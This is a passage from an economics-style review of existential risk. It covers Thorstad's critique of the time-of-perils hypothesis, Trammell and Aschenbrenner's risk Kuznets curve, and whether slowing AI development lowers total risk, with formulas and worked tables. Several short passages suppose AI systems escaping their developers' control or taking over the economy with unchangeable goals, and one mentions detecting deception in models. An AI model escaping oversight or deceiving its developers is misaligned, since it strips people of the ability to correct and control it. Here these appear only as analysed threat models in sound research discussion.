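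If only one century is dangerous, a higher risk again strengthens the case for reducing it. With a later risk of 0.01 percent, the formula gives a value of 20v for cutting this century's risk by a tenth if that risk is 2 percent, and 200v if it is 20 percent. Thorstad doesn't work out this case, but it is the one that fits a single dangerous AI launch followed by safety.

### What a slowdown could cost and still be worthwhile

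Suppose that slower AI development would reduce the chance of catastrophe this century from 20 to 18 percent. If comparable dangers return every century, the reduction is worth 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. A slowdown that left everyone about 12 percent worse off for the whole century, for example through slower growth and delays to new medicines, would cancel the benefit. If AI is instead a one-time danger, after which the risk falls to 0.01 percent a century, the same reduction is worth about 200v. No ordinary loss within this century could outweigh that, because the whole century is worth only v.

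The value of the future matters much less when people have to choose between two existential dangers. For example, waiting for safer AI might raise the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic. An AI catastrophe and the pandemic would destroy the same future, so the choice depends mainly on how likely each one is.

People who believe AI could end the dangerous period can support a long delay that makes AI safer, but not a decision never to build it.

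### Why the danger might end

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, whereas the 160v example requires it to fall by a factor of 2,000 within two centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it well. They argue that richer societies buy more safety, though Thorstad objected to an early version of this argument because it treated consumption, rather than technology, as the source of the danger.

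The astronomer Carl Sagan and Toby Ord both hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut risk so sharply. He first considers greater unity among nations. A government that represents 5 percent of the world's people has some reason to protect everyone, and a world government would have at most twenty times as much. This comparison is rough, because twenty times the motive could cut risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty. He also considers whether governments could become more patient. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations may help a little, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

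Space settlement is a weaker reason to expect the danger to end. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but we are millennia from building them.

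### Could aligned AI end it?

Thorstad deals with AI only in a footnote. He mentions the idea that AI could put a single entity able to manage existential risks in control of civilization, but says the questions this raises are too difficult to address in one paper. His paper leaves out what may be the most important argument for the time of perils hypothesis. Under Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper on the EA Forum, the commenter Larks wrote that AI is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis, and that Thorstad had therefore attacked a straw man.

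Another commenter, titotal, defended the omission, arguing that the idea of an aligned AI that fixes everything is "severely unproven" and needs separate treatment, but later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote. The commenter also doubted that AI would reduce all other risks to almost nothing. If AI permanently halved a 20 percent risk, the value of the future would rise only from 4v to 9v.

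Wei Dai asked what could plausibly keep risk at 10 percent a century forever. A civilization that had developed nearly every feasible technology would no longer be surprised by new inventions, and it could build defences against all the dangers it knew about. Risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or none that anyone could afford. Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works in AI, suggested that AI might remain a threat. If nobody finds a permanent solution to alignment, AI systems could escape control in any century, as long as they are much more capable than people.

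Dai's argument is stronger for weapons and pandemics than for AI, because defences against those don't have to withstand something more capable than their builders.

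## Danger that rises and then falls with wealth: the existential risk Kuznets curve

Wei Dai's civilization becomes safe because it eventually has almost nothing left to invent, but reaching that point could take a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why the danger might fall sooner. As in Jones's work, richer people are less willing to gamble with their lives, so they will pay more for safety. If technology makes the world both more dangerous and richer, the hazard rate could rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rose and then fell as countries developed.

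Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. Part of their argument concerns speed alone and does not rely on economics.

### When danger depends only on the level of technology

If all risk is state risk and the hazard rate depends only on the technology level A, faster progress can't raise the cumulative hazard, because people spend less time at each level. In the extreme case, technology jumps overnight to the level it would otherwise have reached in ten years, then grows as before. The world skips the danger of those ten years, and everything afterwards happens as it would have, but ten years earlier. The hazard rate may rise on the day of the jump, but the world would have reached that higher rate anyway.

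The advance has to last. If technology surges for a year and then drops back to its old path, the world spends that year at a different level of danger but gets through the dangerous period no sooner. A temporary surge therefore increases the total risk if it happens while new technology is making the world more dangerous.

A permanent increase in speed can make survival possible where it was impossible before. In a made-up example where the hazard is 1/A, if A grows as 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If A grows as (1 + t)², the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of lasting survival is 37 percent.

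Stagnation has the opposite effect, because a constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would again have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and new biological dangers. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

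None of this gives a reason to think the danger will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if progress has made the world more dangerous so far, people who speed it up for the sake of safety are acting on "blind hope". The economic part of their argument is meant to show why the danger could be expected to fall.

### The first version of the curve

*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which Aschenbrenner first presented as a draft in 2019, follows Jones's *Life and Growth* in letting society choose what to research. In both models, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). In Aschenbrenner's model, producing consumption goods raises the hazard rate and producing safety goods lowers it. Society puts most of its effort into consumption while it is poor and moves people into safety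 as it grows richer. Under moderate assumptions, the hazard rate rises and then falls.

The economist Nancy Stokey had found a similar path for pollution in 1998. In her model, pollution rises with economic development and later declines if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people grow richer. Aschenbrenner cited her work as the closest to his own.

The curve does not always appear in Aschenbrenner's original model. If danger grows too strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish too quickly, catastrophe eventually becomes unavoidable. Where the curve does appear, even a short period of stagnation substantially reduces the chance of long-run survival. He published the model as a working paper in 2020, and his later paper with Trammell replaced it with a much simpler model. In the new model, researchers no longer choose what to invent. Technology grows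 at a steady rate by itself, and society decides only how much consumption to give up for safety.

### How the planner trades consumption for safety

In the newer model, A measures how much people could consume if they ignored safety, and x is the share of this that they actually consume, between 0 and 1. Consumption and the hazard rate are

C = A·x and λ = c·A^α·x^β,

where c is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger. The sacrifice, 1 − x, includes spending on protection, such as systems for detecting pandemics, and also the income that people lose when they ban a dangerous way of producing something. The exponent α measures how quickly technology increases the danger if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice reduces it.

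With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in the authors' simulation, doubling A doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. Suppose technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, so that their consumption stays the same. The hazard is then 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. Replacing x with C/A gives the general rule:

λ = c·C^β/A^(β−α).

Better technology lowers the hazard at a given level of consumption only if β is greater than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to nothing, which would destroy civilization in another way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is above 1, so that the first sacrifices of consumption reduce the hazard the most. They support this with Shulman and Thornley's (2024) estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk.

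The planner maximizes expected welfare, discounted at a rate ρ. Let V be the value of civilization's whole future to this planner. If people consume 1 percent more today, their welfare rises by 1 percent of C·u′(C), which equals C^(1−γ). The hazard rate rises by β percent, and the expected loss is β percent of λV. The planner cuts consumption until the gain and the loss are equal, so that

λ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

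While people are poor, another unit of consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth relatively little. The gain from consuming more then exceeds the loss even at x = 1, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rate rises α times as fast as technology. As people get richer, the gain shrinks and V grows, until the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety. From then on x keeps falling, but consumption still rises because technology grows faster than x falls. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future, since a higher discount rate only delays it.

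The abrupt switch from no safety spending to serious spending comes from the exact formula Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. They acknowledge this and say that a small change to the formula would allow some safety spending while the hazard is still rising, without changing what happens in the long run.

If a planner chooses safety in this way, there is another argument for speed. People who expect faster growth later value the future more, so they have a reason to protect it better now, even before they are any richer.

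### Why survival needs a curvature above 1

Lasting survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls quickly enough. That depends on γ, the curvature of utility, through the equation λ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V has one too. Consumption grows exponentially, which makes C^(1−γ) shrink exponentially. The hazard rate shrinks with it, and its sum over all time is finite.

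If γ is 1, C^(1−γ) equals 1, and V grows only in proportion to time, because the logarithm of exponentially growing consumption rises linearly. The hazard rate therefore falls as 1/t, just too slowly for its sum over all time to be finite. With the other values from the simulation, it approaches 1/t a year, or about 0.1 percent a year after a thousand years. At that rate, the civilization's chance of still existing halves each time its age doubles.

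When γ is below 1, V eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard rate settles at a constant level. For γ = 0.5 and the other simulation values, that level is 0.5 percent a year, which gives an expected survival of 200 years. A society that stopped growing when its hazard was 0.1 percent a year could expect to last five times as long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster growth can shorten a civilization's life expectancy in this case, although catastrophe is eventually certain either way.

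They concentrate on γ above 1, citing economic studies of how people save and work.

Survival also requires fast enough growth. Suppose γ is 1.5, but technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. With α = 1 and β = 2, survival is possible only if that power is greater than 5. With slower growth, people stay too poor for too long to spend enough on safety.

### What the simulation implies

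Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and technology growth of 2 percent a year. Year 0 represents 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and today is year 75. They set the starting level of technology so that a year of life is now worth four years of consumption, and the constant c so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. They also chose values that put the peak about 25 years from now, partly to make the picture clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

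The chance of lasting survival from today onward is about 65 percent. The figures in the table below come from solving the paper's equations with the same values, and they don't appear in the paper. Today's consumption is set to 1.

| Years from now | Possible consumption | Share consumed | Actual consumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
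| 100 | 7.4 | 39% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 11% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 500 | 22,000 | 0.3% | 66 | 0.02% |

In the long run the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Only about a third of the remaining cumulative hazard comes within the next century. This time of perils lasts for many centuries, whereas Thorstad's highest values for reducing risk today require a much shorter one. Five hundred years from now, people in the model devote 99.7 percent of what they could consume to safety, though they still consume 66 times as much as people do today.

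Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology advances by ten years overnight. The hazard rate immediately rises by 22 percent, but the world skips a decade in which the rate would have been slightly over 0.1 percent a year. This lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011 and raises the chance of lasting survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain takes a long time to appear. The society that leaps forward reaches the peak earlier, so for about the first hundred years it is less likely to have survived to any given date than the society that doesn't leap. A society that stayed at today's level of technology would be more likely than the growing society to still exist at any date within the next 270 years or so, even though its chance of surviving for ever is zero. (Like the table, these two comparisons follow from the paper's equations but are not in the paper.) Someone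 who cares about their grandchildren but not about people in the year 2400 could therefore accept the model and still prefer slower progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in slides from January 2025 that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

Growth isn't the most effective way to make their planner safer. They describe a proportional rise in technology and a proportional fall in the discount rate as having similar effects on safety policy, but the effects on the hazard rate differ more because better technology also creates danger. Late in the simulation, doubling technology (A) lowers the hazard rate by about 13 percent, while halving the discount rate lowers it by about 43 percent.

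### When safety improves on a fixed calendar

The model's planner can buy more safety as soon as people can afford it, but some forms of protection take time however rich people are. A laboratory with more money can install better equipment within months, while a treaty may still take years to negotiate.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, the hazard rate is A(1 + t)^(−2). Protection in this case comes only with the passage of time, and economic growth can't speed it up, so faster growth can make catastrophe certain.

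Under the same formula, a pause can reduce the total risk. Suppose A grows as the square root of 1 + t, but technology first stands still for one unit of time, perhaps a decade, and then follows its old path with that delay. The cumulative hazard falls from 2 to about 1.79, and the chance of lasting survival rises from about 14 to about 17 percent. (The pause is an addition to the original example.) If the hazard depended only on A, the same pause could only have increased the total risk. Here it helps because each new level of technology arrives when protection is better.

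The effect of faster progress on total risk therefore depends on what makes safety improve. If policy responds only to the level of technology, the hazard rate is again a function of A alone, and faster progress lowers the total risk, even under a bad policy, as long as the cumulative hazard is finite. If policy improves only with time, slower progress is safer. Real policy presumably responds to both, and the model provides no evidence about the proportions.

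### Does the danger come from technology or consumption?

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, according to Harris's summary, but rejects it. He objects that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption causes the danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. A society that consumes less would reduce its pollution but would still know how to engineer a deadly virus. If consumption isn't the source of the danger, the fact that rich people are willing to consume less isn't a strong reason to expect safety.

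Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad criticized an earlier draft and that they think the current model withstands the objection. They have a point, since the hazard rate now rises with technology whenever policy stays the same. But in the new model people can still make any technology as safe as they like by giving up enough of what it could produce. At a fixed level of consumption, more advanced technology always makes the world safer. Thorstad's doubt therefore applies to the assumption that β is greater than α, for which Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer little evidence. They do argue that if this assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable however fast the economy grows.

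That assumption may be reasonable for nuclear power, where people can pay for stronger reactors or do without the electricity. It is harder to defend for knowledge that a few people could misuse, or for an AI system that has already escaped its developers' control. Suppose an annual risk of 0.01 percent always remains, however much people give up. This would lower the chance of surviving the next thousand years by only about a tenth, but it would reduce the chance of surviving forever from 65 percent to zero. The claim that growth can secure a permanent future therefore depends much more on the assumption than the claim that richer people will buy more protection.

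It is also doubtful that α and β stay constant, because the same two exponents have to describe nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, AI and whatever people invent centuries from now. Protection may be cheap against one technology and nearly impossible against the next, so the danger could depend a great deal on the order in which inventions arrive. Advanced AI might improve defences enough to raise β, or it might lower β. Nobody has measured either exponent, and even if someone had measured both perfectly for the twentieth century, we wouldn't know which values to use for the twenty-first.

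### When policy is far from optimal

The model has a single planner who decides for the whole world. That planner would never build nuclear weapons for countries to use against one another, because the world would lose from the war. Real countries built them because they feared their rivals, and that fear doesn't necessarily fade as countries grow richer. The same is true of companies racing to build AI. Each bears only a small part of the danger it creates, so it may remain willing to pay far less for safety than the world as a whole would.

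Growiec and Prettner accept the logic of the curve for an economy that people still control, but warn that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. They add that the later turn towards safety may never happen if AI systems with goals that nobody can change come to run the economy before anyone notices that growth is increasing the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that Shulman and Thornley (2024) consider existing policy far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at an ordinary rate. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, but think it greatly understates the real sacrifice because it leaves out income lost to regulation and measures that also serve other purposes.

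For anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous, the gap between what the planner would do and what governments are doing would be enormous. Suppose today's hazard rate, without any sacrifice, were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, or about 10 percent over a decade. With the other simulation values unchanged, the planner would already be giving up about 40 percent of consumption for safety. (This also extends the paper's calculation.) No government is doing anything close to that. Many leaders probably don't believe the danger is so high, but even leaders who did would face strong pressure to leave most of the sacrifice to other countries.

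Faster progress may shorten the dangerous period even if governments always do too little, provided they do more as technology advances. If they never do anything, x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises for ever. Catastrophe is then eventually certain, but slower growth delays it. In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe would reach 50 percent after about 130 years with technology growth of 2 percent a year, and after about 80 years with growth of 4 percent.

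Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slower progress can lower the total risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This describes their model fairly, but it gives no reason to think such a failure is unlikely. The comparison with pollution is only mildly reassuring, because people can see smog and dirty rivers and vote to clean them up, but they cannot learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened.

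### Progress in everything, or progress in AI

The results above concern a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the danger speeds up together. Vaccines arrive earlier, but so do the tools for making dangerous viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result doesn't apply when people speed up only some technologies. They think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

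Some commentators have nevertheless applied the result to AI alone. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article about the 2024 version of the paper, gives the example of safe AI that takes ten steps to develop. Completing the steps in five years instead of twenty reduces the time people are exposed to the danger. The article ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the greatest risk of all. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), written for business readers, similarly claims that when danger already exists, a pause only lengthens the exposure. Both arguments assume that waiting brings no extra protection at any step.

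A slowdown of AI alone could bring such protection, because other fields would keep advancing. In the fixed-calendar example, A could stand for AI capability, and the factor that falls with time could reflect progress in computer security, medicine and government. Slowing AI then lowers total risk by giving these fields time to prepare. But AI may itself supply much of that progress, for instance by finding software flaws or designing vaccines. If AI contributes more to protection than to danger, slowing it would make the world less safe.

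The economic argument depends on how much of future growth comes from AI. If AI is one industry among many, people will keep getting richer and more willing to pay for safety even while AI slows down, so the Kuznets curve gives little reason to object to a slowdown. If AI is expected to raise growth to 10 or 30 percent a year, as in the scenarios studied by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner, slowing AI would postpone most of the new wealth and the safety it would buy. But growth that fast would also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving far fewer years to build protections that take time.

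Society can also try to lower the peak of the curve instead of hurrying over it. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the argument, a commenter doubts that faster growth helps if the peak is very high, as it might be for AI. They would rather spend a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues at the same rate, and think most people who worry about existential risk are already trying to do this. If the peak is unavoidable and can't be lowered, a high peak strengthens the case for speed, because each year near the top is dangerous. But if extra safety spending can lower the peak, society can reduce the risk without accelerating. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also suggests that if AI that transforms the economy could arrive soon, several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones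 could be quite valuable.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose such measures. They write that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They say that the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and that their paper doesn't support that view. They recommend well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress.

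In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the growth rate that minimizes existential risk as "typically positive" and possibly high. Faster progress makes people both richer and safer up to that rate. Beyond it, people have to choose between wealth and safety, which can happen when fast development is itself dangerous. The abstract gives no number for this rate, so a government can't use it to judge whether AI is already advancing too quickly.

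## When the danger comes from taking steps, and how fast they are taken

The argument that faster progress shortens the dangerous period assumes that danger comes from living with a technology. If the danger comes from inventing new technologies, faster progress brings risky inventions sooner and may not make anyone safer. Bostrom described this kind of danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which kind will come next or being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

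A commenter in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper suggested that faster growth just means drawing the balls more quickly. Each ball is as likely to be black as before, so people face the same total risk, only sooner. This is true only if drawing several balls at once is exactly as dangerous as drawing them one at a time.

### How danger grows with speed

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a formula that allows for every possibility. As long as safety policy doesn't change, the hazard rate is

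λ = c·A^α·Ȧ^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress, Ȧ. If technology advances twice as fast, the hazard per month is 2^ζ times as high. But people also cover any given stretch of progress in half the time, so the cumulative hazard for that stretch is multiplied by 2^ζ/2, or 2^(ζ−1). Adding up the hazard level by level gives the same result:

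H = ∫ c·A^α·Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

| ζ | Hazard per month at double speed | Cumulative hazard for the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | double | unchanged |
| 2 | four times | double |

All risk is state risk when ζ = 0. When ζ = 1, each draw from the urn adds a risk that doesn't depend on how many others people make at the same time. The EA Forum entry claims that the length of a transition doesn't generally affect its total risk, which is exactly right only when ζ = 1.

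Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's models also have ζ = 1. With ζ = 1 and α = −1, the formula becomes λ = c·Ȧ/A, so each proportional increase in technology carries the same danger however fast it happens. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, c is the hazard rate divided by the growth rate.

This is an interpretation of *The A.I. Dilemma*, because Jones treats growth and danger as separate numbers and never says that one rises with the other. If a better AI doubled growth without raising the yearly hazard, ζ would be 0.

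### Stopping and slowing down

If all the danger comes from new steps, a society that stops taking them is safe, but one that only slows down may gain no safety in the long run. Suppose 100 risky inventions lie ahead, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and people make five a year. After 20 years they have made all 100, at a total risk of 39 percent. At half that speed, the risk is 22 percent after 20 years but still reaches 39 percent after 40. If people stop after 40 inventions, the total risk stays at 18 percent. Slowing down does give them more time to decide whether to stop.

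When ζ is between 0 and 1, slower progress is more dangerous than faster progress, even though no progress is safest. Suppose ζ is 0.5 and technology advances at a hundredth of its usual speed. The hazard per month falls to a tenth, but each stretch of progress takes a hundred times as long, so its cumulative hazard is ten times as high. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, a society that keeps advancing eventually reaches every level of technology, and its speed determines only how much risk it faces at each one. Stopping is safest because the society never reaches the later levels and so avoids their risks.

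Jones's planner eventually stops if the curvature of utility is high enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a knife-edge result in their more general model, meaning that it disappears under slightly different assumptions.

A temporary pause only postpones the remaining steps, so with ζ = 1 it doesn't change their total risk. With ζ above 1, the effect depends on the speed of development after the pause. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.04Ȧ² per month, and a laboratory advances steadily by ten units in ten months. Its cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33 percent risk. If it instead pauses for five months and then covers the ten units in the next five, at double speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.8 and the risk is 55 percent.

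This could happen if laboratories keep acquiring computer chips during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power it uses. After a one-year pause, a laboratory that used its normal half of that power for research would start at twice its usual speed and, by Gan's equations, complete 18 months of normal development in about 11 months. It could return to its normal speed by cutting research's share to an eighth. If ζ is above 1, a pause therefore works much better with a speed limit afterwards.

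### When people respond by buying more safety

The results so far assume that people don't become more careful when progress speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the planner from their Kuznets curve model, who consumes a share x of what technology makes possible and gives up the rest for safety. This multiplies the hazard rate by x^β. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, Ȧ is proportional to A, and the earlier results still hold with α + ζ in place of α. The hazard rate can still rise and then fall if β is greater than α + ζ.

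Now suppose that progress speeds up briefly after the planner has already begun to give up consumption for safety. The planner balances the value of consumption against the danger, which makes x proportional to

Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)).

People consume less because each sacrifice now prevents more danger. Putting this into the hazard rate and dividing by speed gives the cumulative hazard per unit of progress, which is proportional to

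Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) − 1).

The acceleration lowers the total risk if this exponent is negative, which means that

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. The table shows the effect of briefly doubling the speed, calculated from these formulas.

| ζ | Cumulative hazard per unit of progress, policy unchanged | Cut in consumption the planner makes | Cumulative hazard per unit of progress after the cut |
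|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | half | none | half |
| 1 | unchanged | 24% | 43% lower |
| 2 | double | 43% | 34% lower |
| 5 | 16 times | 75% | unchanged |

A limit of 5 makes faster progress look safe under almost any assumptions, but it depends on very large sacrifices. With ζ = 2, people have to give up 43 percent of their consumption for as long as the acceleration lasts. If a government responded to faster AI progress only by hiring a few more inspectors, the column for unchanged policy would be a much better guide.

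The limit also falls as curvature rises. With β = 2, it is 3 when γ is 2, and only 2 when γ is 3. Higher curvature usually makes the planner more cautious, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that it also makes each cut in consumption more painful, so the planner responds to extra danger with a smaller cut.

Before safety spending begins, the limit is 1, as it is without any policy response. In the simulation of the Kuznets curve, today's society is still about 25 years from giving up any consumption for safety. Anyone applying that simulation to the present would therefore have to use a limit of 1 rather than 5.

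The requirement that β be greater than α + ζ rules out many of the cases in which fast progress would be most dangerous. With β = 2 and α = −1, ζ has to be below 3, so it can't get anywhere near the limit of 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude higher values because people could then survive steady exponential growth only by letting their consumption fall to nothing. Slower growth might save them, however. Suppose α is 0.5, and β and ζ are both 2. If technology grows exponentially and consumption stays fixed, the hazard rate rises without limit. If technology instead grows by the same amount each year, the hazard rate falls as A^(−1.5), and its sum is finite. Lasting survival is then possible only with the slower growth. (This example uses the paper's formula but isn't in the paper.)

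The model also assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with two experiments, when β is about 1 and ζ is 1. Halving the danger means halving consumption for two periods if the experiments take place one after the other, but for only one period if they take place together. The assumption is reasonable for a system that tests wastewater for signs of a pandemic, since it protects people from every laboratory in the area. It doesn't apply to safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself, because two simultaneous experiments need twice as much equipment.

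AI safety probably involves both kinds of effort. A method for detecting deception might work on every new model, but experts who spend a month testing one model can't spend that month testing another. The second kind of work makes acceleration much less attractive than the formula suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

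### The speed that makes total risk lowest

2PM quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that explains why there may be a best speed. If the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1 in the formula above), each additional simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the one before. Faster growth then increases transition risk but reduces state risk, so total risk may be lowest at some finite speed. That speed is above zero if there is any state risk.

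For example, suppose the hazard rate is a + bȦ², where a is the danger of staying at the present level and bȦ² is the danger of moving on. Dividing by speed gives the risk per unit of progress:

a/Ȧ + b·Ȧ.

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, at Ȧ = √(a/b). The table uses made-up values of a = 0.01 and b = 0.04.

| Speed | Risk from waiting | Risk from moving | Total per unit of progress |
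|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.104 |
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

If a society at speed 1 halves its speed, its risk per unit of progress falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and its chance of catastrophe over ten units of progress falls from 39 to 33 percent. If it halves its speed again, the risk per unit rises back to 0.05 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 percent.

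The best speed rises with the danger of waiting. If a is four times as high, the best speed doubles to 1, so the society should keep its current speed. Adding an ordinary step hazard with ζ = 1 does not change the best speed, because it adds the same risk to every row.

Knowing today's hazard rate exactly isn't enough to find the best speed. If bȦ^1.1 replaces bȦ², with a and b unchanged, the hazard rate at speed 1 is still 0.05, but the best speed rises from 0.5 to about 2.3. Two societies at speed 1 could therefore face the same danger today, yet one should halve its speed and the other should more than double it. To tell which situation it was in, a society would have to know how the danger changes with speed.

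The best speed can be positive and still be much lower than the present one. 2PM's advice to business leaders is therefore wrong to claim that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions" on the grounds that the best speed is always positive once danger exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do write in their abstract that the best speed may easily be high, but like their earlier results, this concerns technology as a whole and not AI alone.

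### Does AI danger grow faster than AI progress?

Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and Gan assumes that it is 1 for the step hazard. The most plausible reason for a higher value is that developers have less time to learn from one model before they build the next.

A delay in understanding new models doesn't by itself make faster development riskier. Suppose people need seven months to find and fix each model's dangerous flaws, and the model is dangerous only during those months. Each model then adds the same risk whether its successor arrives after three months or a year. Faster development means more unsafe models exist at once, but for a shorter period overall, and ζ is still 1.

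The result changes if developers build on models that they don't yet understand, for instance by letting those models write code for their successors or test the successors. As an invented example, suppose each new model has a hazard of 0.01, plus another 0.01 for every earlier model whose flaws people are still looking for. If a new model arrives every six months, people are still looking for flaws in one earlier model each time, and eight more models bring a total risk of about 15 percent. If a new model arrives every three months, they are still looking for flaws in two, and the risk from eight models rises to about 21 percent. Overlap between models can therefore make the danger per year grow faster than the pace of development.

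A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, might reduce this overlap. According to Gan, it would limit AI research to using older models, with a nine-month lag in the group's example. People would then have longer to study a model before it helped to build another. In Gan's model, the rule can only slow research down, because relying on a new AI model adds no danger. If ζ is above 1 for the reason just described, the rule would be more useful than it appears from his results.

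Many AI researchers worry about speed. In 17 of the interview transcripts for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the fear came up that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Participants described regulation, institutions and human understanding falling behind. This is some evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show whether doubling the speed would more than double the danger.

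The commenter who raised the urn also mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that work on unsafe artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) is easier to divide among many people than work on a safe version. If so, a laboratory that hires a thousand more researchers will speed up dangerous work more than safety work. This might be less true once AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. If they speed up testing as much as development, each new model will get as much testing as before in fewer months. But the danger would still grow faster than the speed of development if some tests had to run for a fixed time or needed human judgement.

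The reason for the acceleration may matter too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. No single value of ζ could describe both cases, because firms with more resources can also change how much they devote to safety.

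Slower development also gives safety researchers more time to learn, but a model doesn't have to represent this benefit through ζ. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, keeps ζ at 1 for the step hazard and treats safety knowledge as a separate stock that lowers all later danger. If high speed is dangerous in itself, the benefit of slowing down ends as soon as laboratories speed up again, whereas safety knowledge can keep protecting people afterwards. A model that included this stock and also used a high ζ to represent the same research would count the benefit twice.

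If more capable models are more dangerous, that affects α, or more generally how the hazard changes with A, and doesn't imply a high ζ either. But the effect of capability can look very much like an effect of speed when capability and speed rise together. In Gan's full-speed scenario, development becomes 28 times as fast over 18 months while the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, about 255 times. Someone who looked only at those two changes would estimate a ζ of about 1.7, but Gan built the scenario from equal parts of state hazard, which has a ζ of 0, and step hazard, which has a ζ of 1. The rest of the increase comes from capability, which makes each unit of progress nine times as dangerous by the end.

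## Choosing when to launch while other dangers continue

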